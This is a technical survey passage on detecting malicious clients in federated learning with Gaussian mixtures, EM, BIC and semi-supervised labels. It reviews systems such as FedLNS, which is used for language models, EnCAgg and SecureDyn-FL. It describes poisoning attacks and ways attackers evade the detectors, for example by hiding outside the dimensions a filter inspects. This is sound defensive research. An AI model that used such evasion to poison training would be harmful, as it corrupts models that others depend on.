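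When the two groups have different variances, the mixture can also assign a client very close to the global model to the distant group. Suppose the near group has a mean of 2, a standard deviation of 0.2 and a share of 80 per cent, while the distant group has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. A client at distance 1 is five standard deviations from the near group's mean but only two from the distant group's. The distant group's responsibility for it is more than 99.9 per cent, so FLANDRE would discard it even though it is the client closest to the global model. This might catch a free-rider that sends almost nothing, but it could equally exclude an honest client whose data the model already fits well. Giving both groups the same variance would prevent this.

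### One group or two

After the warm-up, FLANDRE splits the clients and discards a group in every round, even if no client is compromised. The published tests all had at least 10 per cent contamination, so they do not show how many honest clients it would exclude when there is none. If all distances follow a single normal distribution, many pairs of overlapping groups fit the distances about equally well, so the server might discard a few clients in one round and half of them in the next.

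The server could instead fit both one group and two, and compare the results. Two groups always fit at least as well because they have more parameters, so the comparison needs a penalty. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is a standard choice:

$$\text{BIC} = -2L + p \log n$$

Here $L$ is the highest log-likelihood found, $p$ is the number of free parameters and $n$ is the number of clients. The server picks the model with the lower BIC. With one feature, the one-group model has two parameters and the two-group model has five. For the six clients above, BIC is 29.3 for one group and 30.8 for two, so the server would keep everyone, including the client with norm 7. With three clients at each of those positions, 18 in all, the two-group model would have the lower BIC. The server may therefore miss a real group of malicious clients in a round with few clients.

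In a large round, BIC may select two groups even when every client is honest. It compares a fit with one bell curve to a fit with two, and honest clients' norms need not follow a bell curve. A few honest clients with much more data than the rest would give the norms a long tail, which two curves fit better than one. Taking the logarithm of the norms before fitting may reduce this problem.

*FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses BIC in the federated training of language models. Each client's feature vector is the change in the parameters of the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network. The server standardises each entry using the median and MAD of the latest values from all clients it has seen. It then fits one model with a single group and another with two. If the single-group model has the better BIC, the server keeps every client. Otherwise, it keeps only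 the group whose members deviate less from those medians.

Li and colleagues tested FedLNS with 200 clients, up to 40 per cent of which trained on random words in place of the correct ones. With 40 per cent malicious and IID data, a GPT-style model reached a perplexity of 1,282 with FedLNS and 1,450 with Multi-Krum, the best of six alternatives. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. But replacing every target word is a crude attack, and they exclude attackers who imitate honest changes to the normalisation layers.

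BIC gave almost the same results as a rule that always splits the clients in two, even with no malicious clients. On IID data without an attack, each of the three language models had the same perplexity to two decimal places under both rules. If BIC had kept every client in even a few rounds, the models would have trained on different updates and their perplexities would probably have differed. BIC therefore most likely split the clients in nearly every round.

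The minimum variance may be the reason. Li and colleagues set it to 0.0001, while dividing by the MAD gives normally distributed features a variance of about 2.2. Giving one client its own group raises $2L$ by about $\log(2.2/0.0001) + 1 = 11$ per feature. With 20 clients in a round, the BIC penalty for the second group's mean and variance is only $2\log 20 = 6$ per feature. BIC therefore favours splitting off a single client, even an honest one, as long as EM starts near such a split. A larger minimum variance would reduce this bias.

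Without an attack, excluding honest clients apparently did little harm on IID data, where the GPT-style model's perplexity was 1,247 with FedLNS and 1,243 with plain averaging. On heterogeneous data, a BERT-style model's perplexity was 644 with FedLNS and 576 with plain averaging, but its results varied a lot between runs.

Small rounds cause another difficulty. FedLNS selects 20 of the 200 clients per round. If 20 of the 200 clients are malicious, about 11 per cent of rounds include no malicious client and another 27 per cent include exactly one. More than a third of rounds therefore have too few malicious clients for EM to estimate their variance. If 80 are malicious, malicious clients are the majority in roughly one round in nine, although they are a minority overall.

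FedLNS partly solves this by comparing clients with stored values from earlier rounds. Training starts only after the server has seen 100 different clients. By then, most of the stored values usually come from honest clients, even if the current round lacks an honest majority. Waiting for more clients improved the model in the first ten rounds of training under attack. The server could also fit the mixture to clients from several rounds, but it would first have to put their features on a common scale because norms change during training.

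### Deciding which group is malicious

When there really are two groups, the server still has to decide which one to exclude. According to *FedGrad* (2023), defences based on clustering typically treat the smaller group as malicious. This assumes that most clients in the round are honest and that all honest clients belong to one group. If 70 hospitals treat adults, 10 treat children and 20 clients are malicious, the children's hospitals are the smallest group. *Robust Federated Personalised Mean Estimation for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (2025) describes the same problem. Malicious clients can be a small fraction overall and still outnumber one of the honest groups. A mixture with only two groups might also put the children's hospitals with the malicious clients, and the server would then exclude both.

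FedGrad splits the clients into two groups with k-means, then looks for one client that is very likely honest. Much as Krum does, it measures each client's distance to its nearest neighbours and picks the client whose neighbours are closest. It labels the group without that client malicious, whatever its size. The server needs an estimate of the number of malicious clients to decide how many neighbours to count. If that estimate is too high, the server counts too few neighbours, and a handful of malicious clients with nearly identical updates could look the most trustworthy.

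FLANDRE excludes the more distant group regardless of the groups' sizes, but this fails if malicious updates are shorter than honest ones. In the earlier example of Little is Enough, the malicious update was about a third as long as an honest one, so FLANDRE would tend to keep the attackers and discard the honest clients. FedTrident instead excludes the denser group. This should work against Little is Enough, because all malicious clients send the same update, but not against attackers who add random noise. Excluding the wrong group is worse than not filtering at all, because it removes honest clients and leaves the attackers in control of the average.

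### EnCAgg: leaving the number of groups open

The number of malicious clients is unknown and can change from round to round, so some systems avoid fixing the number of groups. *FLAegis* (2025) uses spectral clustering, which can infer the number of groups from the similarities between clients. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *EnCAgg* that methods with two fixed clusters discard honest updates when nobody attacks, and keep the wrong cluster when attackers are in the majority. The attackers they consider choose in each round whether to send a malicious or an honest update.

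EnCAgg does not use a mixture model. It assumes that the server knows a few clients to be honest, at least two and at most half of the honest ones, and uses them both to set the scale of the clusters and to identify the honest cluster:

1. The server reduces each update to two numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the updates differ most.
2. It computes the distances between all pairs of known honest clients and picks a fairly short one as its radius. In the tests, one fifth of the distances were no longer than the radius.
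3. It runs DBSCAN, an algorithm that builds clusters wherever enough points lie within the radius of one another. Isolated points stay outside every cluster.
4. It looks for the cluster with the two honest clients whose distance set the radius. If they are both isolated, it takes the cluster whose centre is nearest to them.
5. It keeps the members of this cluster that lie within three radii of a known honest client. This prevents attackers from forming a chain of updates that leads away from the honest ones.
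6. A small neural network adds artificial points around the edge of the cluster, and the server runs DBSCAN again so that isolated honest clients nearby can join. It averages the real updates in the resulting cluster.

The table shows accuracy, in percent, on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients under the "Little is Enough" attack. DPFLA uses k-means with two clusters and keeps the larger one.

| Setting | EnCAgg | DPFLA | FLTrust | Plain average |
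|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 81.6 | 81.5 | 80.6 | 82.0 |
| 10% malicious | 81.0 | 39.5 | 56.5 | 37.1 |
| 60% malicious | 80.7 | 17.1 | 20.2 | 16.8 |

With no attack, DPFLA was half a point less accurate than plain averaging and about as accurate as EnCAgg. Discarding a cluster every round therefore had little effect on average accuracy here, although it could still have harmed clients with rare data. EnCAgg had an advantage under attack, especially when most clients were malicious.

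The comparison between EnCAgg and DPFLA at 60 per cent malicious clients is uneven because DPFLA has no known honest clients. Only 8 of the 20 clients in that test were honest, and EnCAgg's assumptions allow the server to know up to four of them. The server could then average the updates from those four and ignore the rest. Zhang and colleagues do not test this alternative, so it is unclear how much the clustering adds when most clients are malicious. The artificial points seem to add little. In a test on news recommendation, removing them lowered performance by only about 0.1 points, compared with 0.7 for removing the PCA step.

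Reducing each update to two numbers also means that an attacker who knows the method can hide by staying close to the honest clients in the two directions the server examines and altering the update in all the others. Zhang and colleagues tested this attack with 60 per cent of the clients malicious. EnCAgg reached 94.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 76.1 per cent for FLTrust, the best of the alternatives. They report only accuracy, so it is unknown how many malicious updates passed the filter.

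## Adding a few labelled clients: semi-supervised EM

EnCAgg uses a few clients known to be honest to set the scale of its clusters and to identify the honest one. A mixture model can use these clients more directly, by including them in the fit. This makes it a semi-supervised classifier, which the server fits to a few clients of known status and many of unknown status. Here, a client's label is its status, honest or malicious, and is unrelated to the labels on its training examples.

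### A likelihood with two parts

Let $y_i$ be the status of labelled client $i$, and let $p(x \mid k)$ be the density of group $k$, such as a normal distribution. The server looks for the parameters that maximise

$$\sum_{i \text{ labelled}} \log\big(\pi_{y_i}\, p(x_i \mid y_i)\big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i \text{ unlabelled}} \log\Big(\sum_k \pi_k\, p(x_i \mid k)\Big)$$

An unlabelled client could belong to any group, so its term sums over all the groups, as in the unsupervised mixture. A labelled client's term includes only its own group. The weight $\lambda$ ranges from 0, where the server ignores the unlabelled clients, to 1, where every client counts equally. Nigam, McCallum and colleagues (2000) used this weight to sort documents by topic in *Text Classification from Labeled and Unlabeled Documents Using EM*.

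The derivative of a labelled client's term with respect to $\mu_k$ is $(x_i - \mu_k)/\sigma_k^2$ if the client belongs to group $k$, and zero otherwise. For an unlabelled client it is the same expression multiplied by $\lambda r_{ik}$, where $r_{ik}$ is the responsibility. A labelled client therefore acts like one whose responsibility stays fixed at 1 for its own group and 0 for the other. If $w_i$ is 1 for labelled clients and $\lambda$ for the rest, the M-step becomes

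$$N_k = \sum_i w_i r_{ik}, \qquad \pi_k = \frac{N_k}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad \mu_k = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_i w_i r_{ik}\, x_i, \qquad \sigma_k^2 = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_i w_i r_{ik}\,(x_i-\mu_k)^2$$

The objective still never decreases between iterations, because Jensen's inequality gives the same lower bound for the unlabelled part as before and the labelled part needs no bound.

With labels for both groups, the algorithm works as follows.

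1. Fit the means, variances and shares to the labelled clients alone.
2. **E-step.** Compute the responsibilities of the unlabelled clients from the current parameters. Leave those of the labelled clients at 0 or 1.
3. **M-step.** Update the parameters with the formulas above.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the objective barely changes.
5. Flag the unlabelled clients whose responsibility for the malicious group exceeds a threshold, such as 0.5.

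Unlike FLANDRE, this method does not have to discard any clients when there is no attack. The labelled malicious clients anchor the malicious group, so the server can find that no unlabelled client belongs to it.

### A worked example

Suppose the server describes each client by the norm of its update divided by the median norm of the round, so that it can compare clients across rounds. Three labelled honest clients have values of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and two labelled malicious clients have 2.0 and 2.4. Five unlabelled clients have 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.1. We fix both standard deviations at 0.3 to keep the arithmetic short, and set $\lambda$ to 1.

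The labelled clients give starting means of 1.0 and 2.2 and shares of 0.6 and 0.4. For the client at 1.5, the constant in front of the two normal densities cancels, and the probability of being malicious is

$$\frac{0.4\, e^{-0.7^2/0.18}}{0.4\, e^{-0.7^2/0.18} + 0.6\, e^{-0.5^2/0.18}} = \frac{0.026}{0.026 + 0.150} = 0.149$$

The five unlabelled clients' responsibilities for the malicious group add up to 1.151. Adding the two labelled malicious clients gives the group an effective size of 3.151 out of 10, so its share falls to 0.315. The new means are about 1.06 and 2.13. The table shows each unlabelled client's probability of being malicious.

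| Norm divided by median | At the start | After one update | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 1.0 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 1.2 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 1.5 | 0.149 | 0.125 | 0.117 |
| 2.1 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.994 |

The client at 1.5 looks slightly less suspicious after each update, mostly because the malicious group turns out to be smaller than the labelled clients suggested.

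The client at 2.1 starts with a 0.998 probability of being malicious, even if it is honest and has rare data. The model has only two groups, and 2.1 is close to the centre of the malicious group and far from the centre of the honest one. The probability reflects how much more the client resembles the known malicious clients than the known honest ones. It does not account for the possibility that the model's honest group is too narrow.

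### When only honest clients have labels

A server may know a few clients that it trusts but no confirmed attackers. Two steps then have to change. The server fits the honest group to the trusted clients, but it has to start the malicious group elsewhere, for instance at the unlabelled clients that fit the honest group worst. It should also estimate the shares from the unlabelled clients only. The factor $\pi_{y_i}$ in the likelihood assumes that the labelled clients are a random sample of all clients, and clients that the server chose because it trusts them are not. Leaving this factor out of the labelled terms gives the M-step

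$$\pi_k = \frac{1}{n_U}\sum_{i \text{ unlabelled}} r_{ik}$$

where $n_U$ is the number of unlabelled clients. The formulas for the means and variances stay the same.

Suppose the clients at 2.0 and 2.4 in the example lose their labels, leaving three trusted clients and seven unlabelled ones. The client at 1.5 then ends with a 0.24 probability of being malicious. If the server wrongly counted the trusted clients in the shares, that probability would be only 0.11, because including three clients that cannot be malicious would lower the estimated share of malicious clients among the other seven.

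This version no longer protects against splitting off a group when nobody attacks. The malicious group has no labelled clients, so EM can fill it with the most unusual honest clients. The server would need a test such as the BIC comparison of one group and two, which has the weaknesses described earlier.

### Naming the groups and setting the start

Labels show directly which group is malicious, so the server no longer needs a rule about size, distance or density. Nigam and colleagues note that when unlabelled examples vastly outnumber labelled ones, the only significant effects of the labels are to set EM's starting point and name the groups.

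In the worked example, if the server starts from the same means and shares but then treats all ten clients as unlabelled, the client at 1.5 ends at 0.114 instead of 0.117. The two groups are more than three standard deviations apart, so EM needs almost no labels to separate them. *Asymptotic Bayes risk for Gaussian mixture in a semi-supervised setting* (2019) likewise found that, for high-dimensional data with well-separated groups, unsupervised learning was roughly as accurate as learning from labelled and unlabelled data together.

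*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) uses a simulation to compare a two-class model fitted without labels to one fitted with labels for 10 per cent of the items. It measures ranking by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member of one class ranks above a randomly chosen member of the other. In a setting where the unlabelled fit had the classes the wrong way round, labels raised the AUC from 0.27 to 0.72. Swapping the class names would have given 0.73, so the labels improved the ranking only by naming the classes correctly. In the settings where the names were already right, labels did not improve the ranking. They did correct the estimated class proportions; without labels, the model overestimated one class's share by 0.21 when the classes were hard to separate. An error of that size would matter to a server that flags clients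 above a fixed probability.

A few labels are not always enough to name the groups correctly. In *Semi-Supervised Text Classification Using EM*, Nigam, McCallum and Mitchell tried deterministic annealing, a slower variant of EM that is better at avoiding poor solutions. They sorted newsgroup posts into five similar computing topics, with two labelled posts per topic. Annealing found more probable models than EM, but it reached only 51 per cent accuracy, against 58 per cent for EM, because some groups were matched to the wrong topics. Renaming the groups according to the labelled posts raised annealing's accuracy to 55 per cent, and naming every group correctly would have raised it to 67 per cent. Two groups are easier to name than five, but a server with only one or two labelled malicious clients could still confuse the malicious group with the honest one.

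### How labels speed up convergence

Sula and Zheng (2022), in *On the Semi-supervised Expectation Maximization*, worked out how much labels speed up EM. They assume unlimited data and known variances. Suppose one iteration without labels multiplies the error in a group's mean by at most $\kappa$. With labels, the bound becomes $\beta_k \kappa$, where

$$\beta_k = \frac{c_k}{c_k + \ell_k\, \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}}$$

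Here $\gamma$ is the proportion of samples that are labelled, $\ell_k$ is the proportion of labelled samples that come from group $k$, and $c_k$ is the group's average responsibility under the current parameters. If the labelled samples are chosen at random and the current parameters give the group its true share, then $\ell_k = c_k$ and the formula reduces to $1-\gamma$. Labelling 10 per cent of the clients then removes at least a further tenth of the error in every iteration.

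The formula also shows that labels for malicious clients help most in estimating the malicious mean. Suppose malicious clients make up 10 per cent of the total and the server knows the status of 10 per cent of all clients. If half of the labelled clients are malicious, $\beta$ for the malicious group is 0.64 instead of 0.9. If all the labelled clients are honest, $\ell_k$ is zero and $\beta$ is 1, so their labels do not directly speed up the estimate of the malicious mean. They can help indirectly by improving the estimate of the honest group.

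Labels can also make EM converge where it otherwise would not. If $\kappa$ is 1.05, the bound allows the error to grow in every iteration, but with a $\beta$ of 0.9 the product is 0.945 and the error shrinks. Sula and Zheng proved convergence for groups from the exponential family, a broad class of distributions that includes the normal, but only from a start near the true parameters. For two equally likely normal groups with means $-\theta$ and $\theta$ and variance 1, they proved it from any start above $\theta$, if $\theta$ is large enough. Their bound on the error factor in this case is $(1-\gamma)\frac{4}{e^2\theta^2}$, which for $\theta = 1$ is 0.54 without labels and 0.27 with half of the samples labelled.

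Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized EM Algorithm for Gaussian Mixtures under Data Heterogeneity and Partial Labeling*, obtained the same factor without assuming unlimited data or known variances. In their setting, several sites fit one mixture model together and exchange estimates with their neighbours, without a central server. If each site has $n$ samples and knows the labels of $n^*$ of them, the factor by which the underlying EM step contracts the error shrinks by

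$$1 - \frac{n^*}{n}$$

They simulated 30,000 samples from three poorly separated groups. After 3,000 iterations without labels, the algorithm had still not converged, and the logarithm of the mean squared error was −2.16. Labelling 5 per cent of the samples lowered it to −3.77, and labelling more brought smaller further gains, to −3.82 with 10 per cent and −4.20 with 50 per cent.

Labels speed up EM most when one group is rare, as malicious clients usually are. *Gaussian Mixture Model with Rare Events* (Li, Zhou and Wang, 2024) proved that ordinary EM slows almost to a halt as a group's share approaches zero. When the share $\pi$ is small, a client's responsibility for the rare group is roughly $\pi$ times the ratio of the two densities. For clients from the large group, this ratio averages 1. The M-step averages the responsibilities, so it returns almost the same $\pi$ it started with, whether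 or not that value was right. Labelled clients help because they supply a count that does not depend on the current estimate.

Li, Zhou and Wang tested this on 100,000 samples from two normally distributed groups three standard deviations apart. The table shows the average number of iterations that EM needed.

| Share of the smaller group | No labels | 1% labelled | 10% labelled | 50% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
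| 50% | 120 | 106 | 54 | 15 |
| 1% | 436 | 275 | 75 | 16 |
| 0.1% | 734 | 456 | 82 | 16 |

With a 1 per cent minority, the measured contraction factor fell from 0.984 without labels to 0.885 with 10 per cent labelled. The second figure is almost exactly nine tenths of the first, as predicted. Labels also cut the typical error in the parameters from 0.066 to 0.031.

Several hundred iterations take very little time for a server with a few hundred clients, but the server may stop too early. If it stops when the objective levels off, slow progress may trigger the stopping rule while the estimated malicious share is still close to its starting guess. The theory also assumes that even the rare group has many members. A 1 per cent minority had about 1,000 members in these tests, but it would be a single client in a round of 100.

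The same study includes a harder test on real images, in which only 0.225 per cent of the samples belonged to traffic signs. Without labels, the AUC was 0.52, hardly better than guessing. Labelling a quarter of the training samples raised it to 0.95, close to the 0.97 reached with all of them labelled. But that quarter included about 1,000 labelled examples of the rare group, far more than a server is likely to have.

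### How unlabelled clients can make the classifier worse

It seems that extra data should never hurt, since EM could learn nothing from it at worst. Cozman and Cohen (2006), in *Risks of Semi-Supervised Learning*, explain why this is wrong. Let $s$ be the proportion of samples that have labels. As the total grows, the fitted parameters approach those that maximise

$$s\, E[\log p(x, y)] + (1-s)\, E[\log p(x)]$$

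The first part measures how well the model describes the features and the groups together, and the second measures how well it describes the features alone. If the model can represent the true distribution, the same parameters maximise both parts, and unlabelled samples only reduce the noise in the estimates. If it cannot, the two parts generally have different best parameters. Unlabelled samples then bias the fit from the solution for labelled data towards the one for unlabelled data, which may classify worse, and collecting more of them increases this bias.

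Cozman and Cohen give a fictional example about predicting a baby's sex from whether the mother craved chocolate and how much weight she gained. Sex affects the craving and the craving affects the weight, so the two clues are related even among mothers of girls. The classifier wrongly treats them as independent within each sex. With labelled data, it still makes the best possible predictions, which are wrong in 15 per cent of cases. With a huge amount of unlabelled data, the error rises to 22 per cent. The model can represent the link between the clues only through the difference between the sexes, so fitting it to unlabelled data exaggerates that difference. The estimated share of mothers who gain little weight is 78 per cent for girls and 7 per cent for boys, when the true figures are 60 and 25 per cent.

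Features of client updates could cause the same error. Honest clients with more data tend to send updates with larger L1 and L2 norms, so the two norms are correlated. A model that treats them as independent within each group can fit this correlation only by moving the groups apart. It might then separate clients with a lot of data from clients with little, and classify those with a lot as malicious because the labelled attackers also sent updates with large norms.

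In another example by Cozman and Cohen, two normal groups have means (0, 1.5) and (1.5, 0), and 60 per cent of the samples belong to the first. The features have a correlation of 0.8 in the second group, but the classifier treats them as independent. It is given the true means and variances and estimates only each group's share of the samples. With labelled data, it estimates the first group's share correctly as 0.6 and has an error of 7.4 per cent. With unlabelled data, the estimate is 0.545 and the error is 8.1 per cent. The best boundary with the same slope has an error of 7.0 per cent, so even the correct share does not produce the best classifier when the model is wrong. If the correlation is −0.8 instead, the unlabelled data move the boundary closer to the best one and improve the classifier.

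Unlabelled clients are also more likely to help when the server has few labels. On census data, Cozman and Cohen found that unlabelled records improved a classifier trained with 30 labelled records but could worsen one trained with many more. With few labels, the estimates are so noisy that unlabelled data can reduce the overall error even if they add some bias. This is more likely when the model uses more features. A server with five labelled clients and a dozen statistics per client is therefore more likely to gain from its unlabelled clients than to lose. It has more reason for caution once it has dozens of labels.

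Cozman, Cohen and Cirelo (2003), in *Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models and Bayesian Networks*, name two further problems that they do not analyse. Labelled and unlabelled samples may come from different distributions, and the unlabelled samples may include groups with no labelled members. Both are likely in federated learning. Trusted clients may have cleaner or more typical data than the rest, and a new attack would form a group that the labelled attackers do not represent.

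### Reducing the influence of unlabelled clients

With 5 labelled and 95 unlabelled clients and a $\lambda$ of 1, the labelled clients have only 5 per cent of the total weight. A $\lambda$ of 5/95 (about 0.05) would give the two sets equal weight. In the worked example, lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.1 gives the client at 1.5 a probability of 0.142, close to the 0.149 from the labels alone.

Nigam and colleagues choose $\lambda$ by leave-one-out cross-validation. They set aside each labelled document in turn, fit the model to the rest, and check whether it classifies that document correctly. They then pick the $\lambda$ that gives the most correct classifications. A value between 0 and 1 sometimes gave better results than either extreme. With only five labelled clients, the number of correct classifications can only range from 0 to 5, so many values of $\lambda$ would tie and the server would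 need another way to choose between them.

Changing $\lambda$ also can't correct every error in the model. Cozman, Cohen and Cirelo point out that it can produce the best boundary only if the solutions for labelled and unlabelled data lie on opposite sides of that boundary. In the example with two normal groups, this happens when the correlation is −0.2, and the best mixture then gives the labelled data about 8 per cent of the weight. When the correlation is 0.8, both solutions lie on the same side, and any weight on the unlabelled data makes the classifier worse. Removing a feature sometimes helps more. They also suggest treating a loss of accuracy after adding unlabelled data as a sign that the model is wrong, and collecting a few more labels instead of thousands of unlabelled samples.

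Letting one class consist of several groups, as Nigam and colleagues do, removes the cause of the problem. A newsgroup about sport, for example, contains posts on both hockey and baseball. With this model, a labelled client would have a responsibility of zero for groups of the other class, and EM would estimate its responsibilities for the groups of its own class. The probability that an unlabelled client is honest would be the sum of its responsibilities for the honest groups.

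Allowing a second honest group could help the honest client at 2.1 in the worked example. Suppose the server learns that another client with a value of 2.1 is honest. If it still uses one honest group, the honest mean moves to 1.28, and a model fitted only to the labelled clients gives the unlabelled client at 2.1 a 0.95 probability of being malicious. If the newly labelled client instead starts a second honest group with the same standard deviation, the probability falls to 0.65, though the server might still flag the client.

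Regularisation pulls estimates away from extreme values, which limits the damage a few samples can do. Nigam and colleagues add one imaginary document to each class when they estimate the shares. Adding one imaginary client to each group in the worked example would make the malicious share after one update (1 + 3.151)/(2 + 10), or 0.346, instead of 0.315. The share can then never reach zero, even if a round contains no malicious clients. With few real clients, however, the imaginary ones noticeably change the estimate.

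*Contrastive Pessimistic Likelihood Estimation for Semi-Supervised Classification* (Loog, 2015) proposes a more cautious method. It starts from the classifier fitted to the labelled data and changes the parameters only if this improves the likelihood under the least favourable labelling of the unlabelled data. The new classifier's log-likelihood on the full training set is therefore never lower than the old one's. For linear discriminant analysis, which gives all groups the same covariance matrix, Loog essentially proves that it is strictly higher. The guarantee applies only to likelihood, so the server could still flag more honest clients than before, although classification errors on new data also fell in Loog's experiments.

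### Full covariance or independent features

When the server uses several statistics per client, it can model their correlations with a full covariance matrix or ignore them and use only the variances on the diagonal. The table shows the number of parameters in a model with two groups and ten features.

| Covariance model | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Full, separate for each group | 131 |
| Full, shared by both groups | 76 |
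| Independent features, separate variances | 41 |
| Independent features, shared variances | 31 |

Treating the features as independent makes the model overconfident when they are correlated within each group. Suppose the server uses the L1, L2 and maximum norms, malicious and honest clients are equally common, and malicious clients average two standard deviations higher on each norm. Consider a client that lies 1.5 standard deviations above the honest mean on all three. One norm alone gives a malicious probability of 0.73. A model that treats the three norms as independent counts nearly the same evidence three times and gives 0.95. If their correlation within each group is 0.9, the correct figure is 0.74. Nigam, McCallum and Mitchell observe the same tendency in text, where assuming that words are independent pushes probabilities towards 0 or 1, but they add that the classifications can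 still be right even when the probabilities are far too extreme. A server that removes every client above 0.5 may therefore do well with this model, but treating 0.95 as a 5 per cent risk of error would understate the risk.

A full covariance matrix can also reveal unusual combinations of features that look normal individually. Suppose the L1 and L2 norms of honest updates have a correlation of 0.9, and a client is one standard deviation above average on the L2 norm and one below on the L1 norm. This could happen if an attacker concentrates its changes in a few parameters. About one in 22,000 honest clients would be at least this unusual, compared with 37 per cent if the norms were independent.

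With ten features, the server needs at least 11 clients in a group to estimate a covariance matrix it can use to compute the densities, so two labelled malicious clients are far too few to start the malicious group. With somewhat more than 11, the estimate is usable but very noisy, and EM can fit a group to a handful of clients that happen to lie almost in a plane.

Sharing one covariance matrix between the groups avoids most of this, because every client contributes to it. But a shared matrix fits badly if the groups differ greatly in spread. Under the Little is Enough attack, all malicious clients send the same update, so their spread is zero and a shared matrix would greatly overestimate it. *Convergence and Optimality of the EM Algorithm Under Multi-Component Gaussian Mixture Models* (2025) also proves that having to estimate even a shared matrix makes EM slower than when the matrix is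 known.

The server can also mix a group's own covariance $\Sigma_k$ with the shared one:

$$\Sigma_k^{\text{new}} = (1-a)\,\Sigma_k + a\,\Sigma_{\text{shared}}$$

When $a$ is near 1, the model is nearly as stable as one with a shared matrix. As the server gathers more labelled malicious clients, it can lower $a$ and let the groups' matrices differ. With only a handful of labels, it is safer to use a shared matrix and a few non-redundant features.

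## Where the labels come from, and the systems that use them

A semi-supervised classifier needs labelled examples, which the server can get from clients that its operator controls, early rounds when attacks are unlikely, updates computed on a small trusted dataset, or simulated attacks. Any of these sources can bias the classifier.

### Examples of honest updates

The safest labels come from clients that the operator runs itself, such as staff phones in a keyboard project. Equipping and maintaining these clients costs money, so there are usually too few to give a good estimate of how much honest updates vary. With three clients, the estimated standard deviation of a normally distributed feature is less than half the true value 22 per cent of the time. In those cases, a server that flags anything beyond three estimated standard deviations would flag at least 13 per cent of honest clients.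 Staff phones also probably contain few messages in minority languages, so the phones of people who write in those languages may look malicious. *Bant* (2025) lists strong dependence on the choice of trusted devices as a weakness of earlier defences.

Treating the first rounds as clean takes almost no work and gives the server many more examples of honest updates. But an attacker who joins early can make malicious updates part of what the server treats as normal. Even if the first rounds are clean, they soon become outdated, because update norms shrink and update directions become less alike as the model improves. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) also relies on a warm-up period, although it tracks clients' reported losses rather than their updates. In its test, the malicious client behaved normally until the warm-up ended.

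A server with a trusted dataset can train the current model on it and label the resulting gradients honest, which gives it fresh labeled gradients every round. Wang, Chen and colleagues note that FLTrust and a similar method, Zeno++, do not need an honest majority because they use trusted data. The dataset can be tiny. *FedGraM* (2025) uses one example per class, though it runs these examples through the clients' models instead of computing gradients from them.

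Making the trusted data representative is harder. Wang, Wang and Wang (2025) give the example of next-word prediction. People in different regions write differently, so text in one style is a poor standard for judging everyone's updates. Collecting text from the clients would solve this but defeat the purpose of federated learning. Even data from elsewhere can raise privacy concerns if they closely resemble the clients' own, according to *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025).

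### Simulated attacks

None of these sources provides labelled malicious clients. The server can simulate them by reversing or scaling honest updates, or by training on data with flipped labels. This is easy once the server has honest data, but nobody can simulate every attack, so the classifier may miss those its designers didn't think of. Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *FLAD* to Attack-adaptive Aggregation, a defence that trains a neural network on honest and simulated malicious updates.

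Labelled attacks can even make a new attack look more honest. In the worked example of semi-supervised EM, the labelled honest clients had an average norm of 1.0 times the median and the labelled malicious clients 2.2 times, both with a standard deviation of 0.3. Suppose a new attacker sends short updates, with a norm of 0.3 times the median. That norm is 2.3 standard deviations below the honest mean, so a detector fitted only to honest updates might flag it. But it is 6.3 standard deviations below the malicious mean, so the starting model gives it a probability of about one in 50 million of being malicious.

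Simulating both kinds of attack helps only if the model has a separate malicious group for each. If half of the simulated attackers were at 0.3 and half at 2.2, a single malicious group would have a mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 0.95, and honest clients would lie close to its centre. Dou and colleagues observe that existing detectors often flag honest clients when targeted and untargeted attacks occur together.

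### SecureDyn-FL: labels collected, but apparently not fitted

Soomro, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *SecureDyn-FL*, describe a system for training an intrusion detector on traffic from internet-connected devices. A trusted auditor checks the clients' updates, which arrive encrypted, before the server combines them. The auditor uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a feature vector $x$ lies from a group with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

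$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

For a single feature, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean. For several features, it also accounts for the correlations between them. In the earlier example of two norms with a correlation of 0.9, the client with a high L2 norm and a low L1 norm has a distance of 4.47, while a client one standard deviation above average on both has a distance of 1.03.

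In each round, the auditor does the following.

1. It fits a Gaussian mixture to the clients' updates and blends the new parameters with the old ones: $\theta_t = \alpha\theta_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\theta_{\text{new}}$, where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1.
2. It computes each client's Mahalanobis distance from the centre of the client's own group, and the change in this distance since the previous round.
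3. It compares the norm of the update, the distance and the change with three thresholds. It accepts clients that pass all three, gives less weight to those that deviate moderately and rejects those that deviate a lot.

In a separate description of its training, the auditor collects labelled honest and malicious gradients, splits them into training and validation sets, and fits a mixture with EM, starting with two groups and then adjusting the number with BIC. However, Soomro and colleagues do not describe any way for the labels to affect the fit, such as fixing the responsibilities of labelled clients at 0 or 1, and they write that the auditor needs no labelled examples of attacks. The labels therefore probably only name the groups or help to check the result, which would make this an unsupervised mixture. Soomro and colleagues do not explain where the labelled malicious gradients come from,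 so it is unclear whether these gradients resemble the attacks in the tests.

The auditor must identify which group is honest and which is malicious. If two successive fits list the groups in opposite order, blending the fits mixes the honest mean with the malicious one. The auditor also measures each client's distance from its own group, so a malicious client at the centre of the malicious group has a distance of zero. If its norm is typical and it behaves the same way every round, it passes all three thresholds. Measuring every client's distance from the honest group would avoid this.

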